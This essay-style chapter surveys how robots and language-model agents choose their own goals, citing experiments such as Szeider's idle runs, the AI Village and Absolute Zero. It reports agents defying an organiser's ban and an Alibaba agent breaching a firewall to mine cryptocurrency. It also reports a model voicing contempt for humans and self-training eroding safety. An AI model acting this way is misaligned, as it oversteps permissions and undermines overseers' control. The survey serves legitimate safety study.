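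Torne and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that using a proxy as a guide is safer than maximising it. In one illustration, a proxy estimated from noisy human answers had three peaks, only one of which was at the target. An agent that maximised the proxy could get stuck at a wrong peak. Their agent explored around all three peaks and learned to reach each one, including the target. This illustration shows the effect of accidental errors in the proxy, but not what happens when an agent finds and exploits such errors. None of these experiments measured what happens when an agent optimises hard against a learned model of human interest or approval.

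Their solution also depends on the agent being able to check whether it has reached the target without consulting anyone's answers. The agent has no such test for whether a goal is interesting or whether a family approves of it, because there is nothing to check the judgement against. The best substitute is probably for people to inspect some of the results closely, without telling the program which ones, and to keep those inspections out of its training. A family could look under the apples now and then. They would find hidden damage only after it had happened, but the robot would not have been trained to pass the inspection.

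### How much room is left for discovery

Restricting an agent can help it discover more. The filter in Crafter removed most of the agent's opportunities to practise, but the agent learned more tasks because the filter mostly removed repetition. The arm that concentrated on one cube learned a skill that the unrestricted arms had not. In both cases, time was the main limit, and the restriction helped the agent use it well.

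Safety rules are different because they exclude outcomes whether or not the agent would learn from them. They may still leave plenty to explore. If the family forbids the robot to touch three of ten objects that can each be in ten places, the other seven still have 10 million arrangements, more than it could ever try. The robot loses more when other skills depend on a forbidden action. If it may never hold a glass, it can't learn to wash one, fill one or put one away.

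Under the purpose framework, a safety rule can either have absolute priority or compete with other desires. In one version of this competition, the robot chooses a desire at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \pi_i u_i}$, where $\pi_i u_i$ is the desire's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the robot favours the highest score. If safety scores 5, novelty scores 2 and $\beta$ is 1, the robot chooses novelty about 5% of the time. That would be reasonable for deciding when to recharge, but over 100 choices near the vase, the robot would put novelty ahead of safety about five times. A rule against irreversible harm therefore needs absolute priority, which Baldassarre and colleagues allow.

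Even an absolute rule covers only what somebody thought to include. The family could have forbidden the robot to touch the vase, but the visitor's bag wasn't in the house when they wrote their list. A robot that may handle only listed objects would leave the bag alone, but it would also ignore a new laundry basket that the family would like it to learn to use. A designer who supplies candidate goals for an agent to prune faces the same choice, since the agent can't choose a goal outside the set. A list that nobody updates is a simple example of the outdated guidance that Sheth and colleagues warn about.

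The robot could instead ask the family before it handles any new kind of object. One question a day would be no trouble, but a robot that found something new every minute would ask 480 questions in eight hours. The comparisons in Torne and colleagues' method can arrive hours late without harm, whereas permission has to come before the robot acts. If the robot asked only once about each kind of object and then explored freely with those the family approved, the number of questions would stay manageable and the robot would still have a great deal to discover. Under this rule, it would have left the visitor's bag shut. It might still have knocked the vase off the shelf with its elbow while practising something the family had approved, because limiting the robot's goals does not prevent accidents while it pursues them.

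## Language-model agents that choose their own tasks

Unlike the household robot, which can aim only at outcomes that its state description distinguishes, an agent built on a language model can aim at anything it can put into words. A language model, often called a large language model (LLM), is a neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, usually with further training to follow instructions. Software around the model turns it into an agent by running the code it writes or opening the files it specifies, then feeding the result back to it.

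Such an agent doesn't need to cluster the states it has visited. The software asks for a task and the model writes one:

$$g_t \sim p_\theta(g \mid x, m_t).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, in which somebody instructs the model, and $m_t$ is whatever the agent has saved from earlier work. The network's weights, $\theta$, come from training and determine how probable each goal is. The formula contains no novelty score. When the prompt is short and the memory is empty, the goal comes almost entirely from the weights, and so from the text and further training that the developer chose.

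Success is also harder to test. For a goal such as "write a guide to this folder", the only goal-achievement function may be the model's own judgment that it has finished. Novelty is no easier to define. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) points out that codebases and scientific literature rarely have a tidy state space, so the agent has to choose its own lines of inquiry. It must also distinguish between what it has learned from its surroundings and what the model learned in training. A file about prime numbers can be new to the agent's memory even if the model learned the material in training. Tian and colleagues measured novelty by the code an application had run, but this helps only where there is code to run.

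### A small model with a memory file

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent of this kind from Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights. In each run, the agent reads any message from the user and writes itself a task, which can refine or replace the user's request. It plans, writes code and looks at the result, repeating these steps until it considers the task done, and then saves a summary to a file. The software clears the agent's messages after each run, but the agent can read that summary and any other files it has written in later runs.

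When given no user message, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers. It solved these tasks very well. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to the training data, where such exercises are common, and suspect that nobody had trained the model to come up with tasks.

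Some of the repetition came from gaps in the memory file. The agent sometimes failed to record a completed task, or recorded the result without the task, and then set itself the same task again. It produced the most varied tasks when the prompt encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. The agent looked at the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to explore, and then it often read the same ones in a loop.

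The user had the weakest influence. When the researchers asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next task sensibly, but it didn't save the request, so the effect soon vanished. Nachkov and colleagues conclude that an agent's implementation or system prompt (its standing instructions) always constrains its goals, even when the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". They observed only one small model and reported no counts, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often.

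### Ten cycles without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) compared six larger models from four companies. Each agent could save notes and message a human operator, who replied only when asked, but it could not browse the web or run code. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote itself a note that started the next cycle. Szeider ran each model three times for ten cycles and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

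| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent designed a search algorithm modelled on ants that mark bad routes as well as good ones. It wrote a simulation it had no way to run, then found four bugs by working through the code. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. When it read its notes instead, it designed a new experiment with broader predictions. An Opus agent started from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after all its planks are replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

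No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after its session ended. The lack of requests for more capabilities is the most informative of these results, because an agent could have sent the operator a request at any time. Trying to keep itself running would have been much harder with only a notebook and a message box.

The eighteen runs suggest that the models differ. If all six had drawn from the same mix of patterns, there would have been only about a 3% chance that three or more of them would each stick to one pattern in all three runs. But Szeider ran the models with little or no randomness in their word choice, so three runs of one model are closer to repeats than to independent samples. The categories also came from the same runs they describe.

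The runs are much weaker evidence about rare behaviour. Something that happens in 15% of runs would still fail to appear in 18 runs about one time in twenty. With only three runs per model, a behaviour that happens in 63% of a model's runs would be missed just as often. An agent that asked for more power in one run out of ten could easily have been missed.

The prompt and the operator's replies also shaped the agents' goals. The prompt told the agents that they had no external task, but it also described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. When an Opus agent drew a loose connection to a theorem in logic, the operator challenged it, and the agent turned to scientific theories instead. Sonnet and Opus agents sent about eight messages per run and o3 agents fewer than one, so the runs with the most introspection also tended to have the most human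 input. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and model design, and does not claim that the agents are conscious.

### Changing the prompt or the surroundings

The agents were similarly consistent when they had a computer to program. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) repeatedly gave an agent a clean machine and told it to decide what to do. Anthropic's Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complex patterns on a grid. OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list app. The programming language varied between restarts. Ou doesn't give the number of restarts.

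After 42 rounds of additions, both programs had become too disorganised to maintain. Ou then told Claude to spend roughly 80% of its effort improving existing work and 20% exploring. Although this instruction included no specific goal, it changed the goals Claude set itself. Claude stopped adding shallow features and moved into more advanced mathematics of the same kind of simulation.

Prompts that appear to leave the choice open often contain suggestions. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of language-model agents, the default prompt told each agent that it had "no set goal" and then listed exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting as possibilities. Another version of the prompt encouraged agents to invent things. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, these agents made more objects for a while but spent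 less effort gathering resources, and their society became less stable.

An agent's environment also affects what it does. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested nine models in environments containing files from public-service scenarios. With open-ended prompts, agents read the files in 97% of runs but produced something in only 17%. With an explicit task, they read the files in 50% of runs and produced something in 86%. The agent said it needed an instruction in about a third of the open-ended runs, compared with 1.2% of runs in an empty test environment.

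These agents often failed by forming no goal at all, while the household robot failed in the opposite way, by opening whatever it could reach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception. When the prompt named the files but set no task, it worked on something that could affect a decision in 87% of runs, and in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. We therefore can't assume that the next model will be cautious because most models were.

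An agent can read widely without being curious. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments where agents were working on assigned tasks. In one set of tests, agents saw documentation for a command that would return the solution in their environment. They saw it in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. A novelty bonus would have drawn an agent to the odd command. Some of the models may have avoided it because using it looked like cheating, which would make the result a poorer measure of curiosity.

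### Free weeks in the AI Village

The longest public trial is the AI Village, which the research group AI Digest started in April 2025. Agents from several companies have their own computers, internet access and a group chat. According to Kozobarich, the village has grown from four agents to 27, which run for eight hours a day. The organisers usually assign a goal for one to three weeks, but occasionally let the agents choose. Most of the published accounts are summaries by Claude models, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors.

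AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) recounts that in October 2025 the organiser banned the agents from creating documents or spreadsheets and from reporting supposed software bugs, most of which were the agents' own mistakes. According to AI Village's review of the year, GPT-5 and o3 had already become notorious for neglecting assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks.

During that week, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made generative art, o3 tried to build a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and GPT-5 archived research papers. Claude Opus 4.1 compared online course providers and, on the third day, began a document on AI governance despite the ban. The same model had philosophised in all three of Szeider's runs, so its preference for philosophy depended at least partly on the setting. In the village it had a web browser, other agents to work with, and memories of practical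 projects.

The ban on bug reports didn't last either. In another free week that December, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), two Gemini agents compiled an "Atlas of Friction", a catalogue of imaginary faults. The organiser explained again that the agents were making input errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro then concluded that its project was based on misinterpretations and dropped it. Correcting the agent's belief was enough to end its goal, without the organiser proposing a new one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had received the same correction in October, so either it hadn't saved the lesson or the lesson had stopped affecting its choices.

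By February 2026 the agents had a long history, and many chose it as their subject. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes a handbook about the village, a timeline that grew from 276 to 487 events, and 52 essays by Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly on the problems of groups of agents. Another summary, AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, says the village had "spent two days building its own museum". The organiser's message had encouraged the agents to pick something new and different, but it also announced the retirement of the longest-serving agent, which may have turned their attention to the past.

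The warehouse robot's program counts every visit automatically, but a village agent writes its own memory. After every 40 actions it decides what to keep, and its next session begins with that summary in the prompt. In *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an organiser explains that agents can develop a persona partly through their own decisions about what to remember. These decisions also give the agent more influence over its later goals than a visit count does. However, the agent can later treat a mistake as fact, because a summary can keep a conclusion and omit the doubts about it.

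### Problems a model writes for itself

A language model can also propose tasks to train on. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes programming puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input 3 gives the output 7. The model may have to predict the 7, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Software runs the code to check that the puzzle works and that the answer is right, so the goal-achievement function doesn't depend on the model's own assessment.

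The model earns 1 for a correct answer. For writing a puzzle it earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar r$ is the share of its own attempts at the puzzle that succeed. If it solves a puzzle in four of eight attempts, the puzzle earns 0.5. One success in eight earns 0.875, and no successes earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a preference for moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for the hardest puzzle that the model solves at least once. Very hard puzzles usually produce no successes at all, so with eight attempts the best average reward goes to puzzles that the model solves about 26% of the time.

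Training that began with a single program that returns its input raised the average score of a 7-billion-weight coding version of Qwen2.5 from 40.2 to 50.4 on standard coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the puzzles didn't directly cover. The method added 3.2 points to the score of a weaker model, Llama 3.1, while training on human-written problems added 4.5. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since all these models had already learned from vast amounts of human text.

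Further tests showed that little of the gain came from learning to choose puzzles. The general-purpose Qwen model scored 39.8 before training and 46.8 after training with the full method. It still reached 45.4 when the researchers trained it only to solve puzzles and used a prompt to have it write them. When they allowed only puzzles about predicting the output, it reached 43.3. The researchers' choice of puzzle types therefore mattered more than the reward for difficulty. In the prompt, they also asked for puzzles that demanded "deep algorithmic reasoning" and were suitable for an IQ test. The model chose the individual programs within a goal space that the researchers had defined in some detail.

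Zhao and colleagues also report several worrying passages in the Llama model's reasoning. In one, it planned a puzzle to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Much of this restates the assignment, since the prompt called for a hard puzzle for a test subject and the reward favoured puzzles the solver usually fails, but the model added the contempt for humans. One passage is weak evidence of a harmful goal, but the researchers conclude that such systems still need oversight.

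*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that a model became less safe after Absolute Zero training, with a safe rate of 63.5%. Training the model to imitate its self-made data, instead of rewarding it for success, lowered the rate further, to 52.25%. According to the paper, bad examples in that data are unlikely to be the cause. Practising harmless puzzles may have overwritten some of the model's earlier safety training.

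### What keeps self-training from collapsing

Later systems vary the source of the tasks and the reward for proposing them. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several of them. R-Zero writes mathematics questions, rewarding those the solver is uncertain about and penalising repetition. Agent0 also rewards tasks that make the solver use tools, and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. SPICE bases its questions and answers on documents from outside the model.

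The check that decides which self-written tasks may enter training seems to matter a great deal. When *Survive or Collapse* (2026) removed it, training collapsed irreversibly, whatever the rewards. This happened with both Python puzzles and a much simpler artificial language, so a quirk of Python is unlikely to be the cause. When the solver's reward came from inside the model, giving the task-writer access to true answers even sped up the collapse. A person who writes the check doesn't choose any of the tasks, but the model soon runs out of useful ones without that check.

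Generated problems can also be less varied than they appear. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), earlier systems enforced variety only within each batch, so old kinds of problem came back in later rounds. They also judged variety by wording, so they could count two problems as different even if both exercised the same skill. A robot makes much the same mistake if it treats every change in a wall's colour as a new state.

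*G-Zero* (2026) extends self-training to open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer. One part of the system looks for the model's weak points and writes hints, and another part learns from the hints. The paper presents this as a step towards systems that align themselves without human judgements. A gain in ability is not enough to support that claim, because a signal computed entirely inside the model has no independent information about what people want.

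### Goals that nobody wrote

The designer argument for robots relied on a programmer having written down a criterion, such as novelty multiplied by reachability. It applies well to Absolute Zero, because its researchers wrote the reward for useful difficulty. It applies poorly to Claude's Game of Life, because although Anthropic trained the model, there is no reason to think anyone there decided what it should build on an empty computer.

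LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. LawZero, an organisation developing an alternative kind of AI, argues that a model learns to pursue goals by imitating people who write about theirs, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens this tendency. Its most striking example is an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a connection out through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The agent was running on real company systems, where it could do far more than Szeider's agents could.

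The argument better explains why a language model can have goals than why it has any particular one. The mining could have been an end in itself or a misguided means to an assigned task, and the incident alone doesn't show which. Imitation also doesn't explain Claude's choice of the Game of Life very well, because, as Ou notes, it is far from the most common programming exercise. Ou suspects that later training gave Claude a taste for such systems, but has no direct evidence.

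Developers are still responsible for these defaults, since they choose the training and can test the result before release. But developers have less control over the defaults than a robot's programmer has over a novelty measure. The programmer can edit the line that sends the robot to room C, but a developer who wanted Codex to stop building to-do apps would have to retrain it and then watch what it built next.
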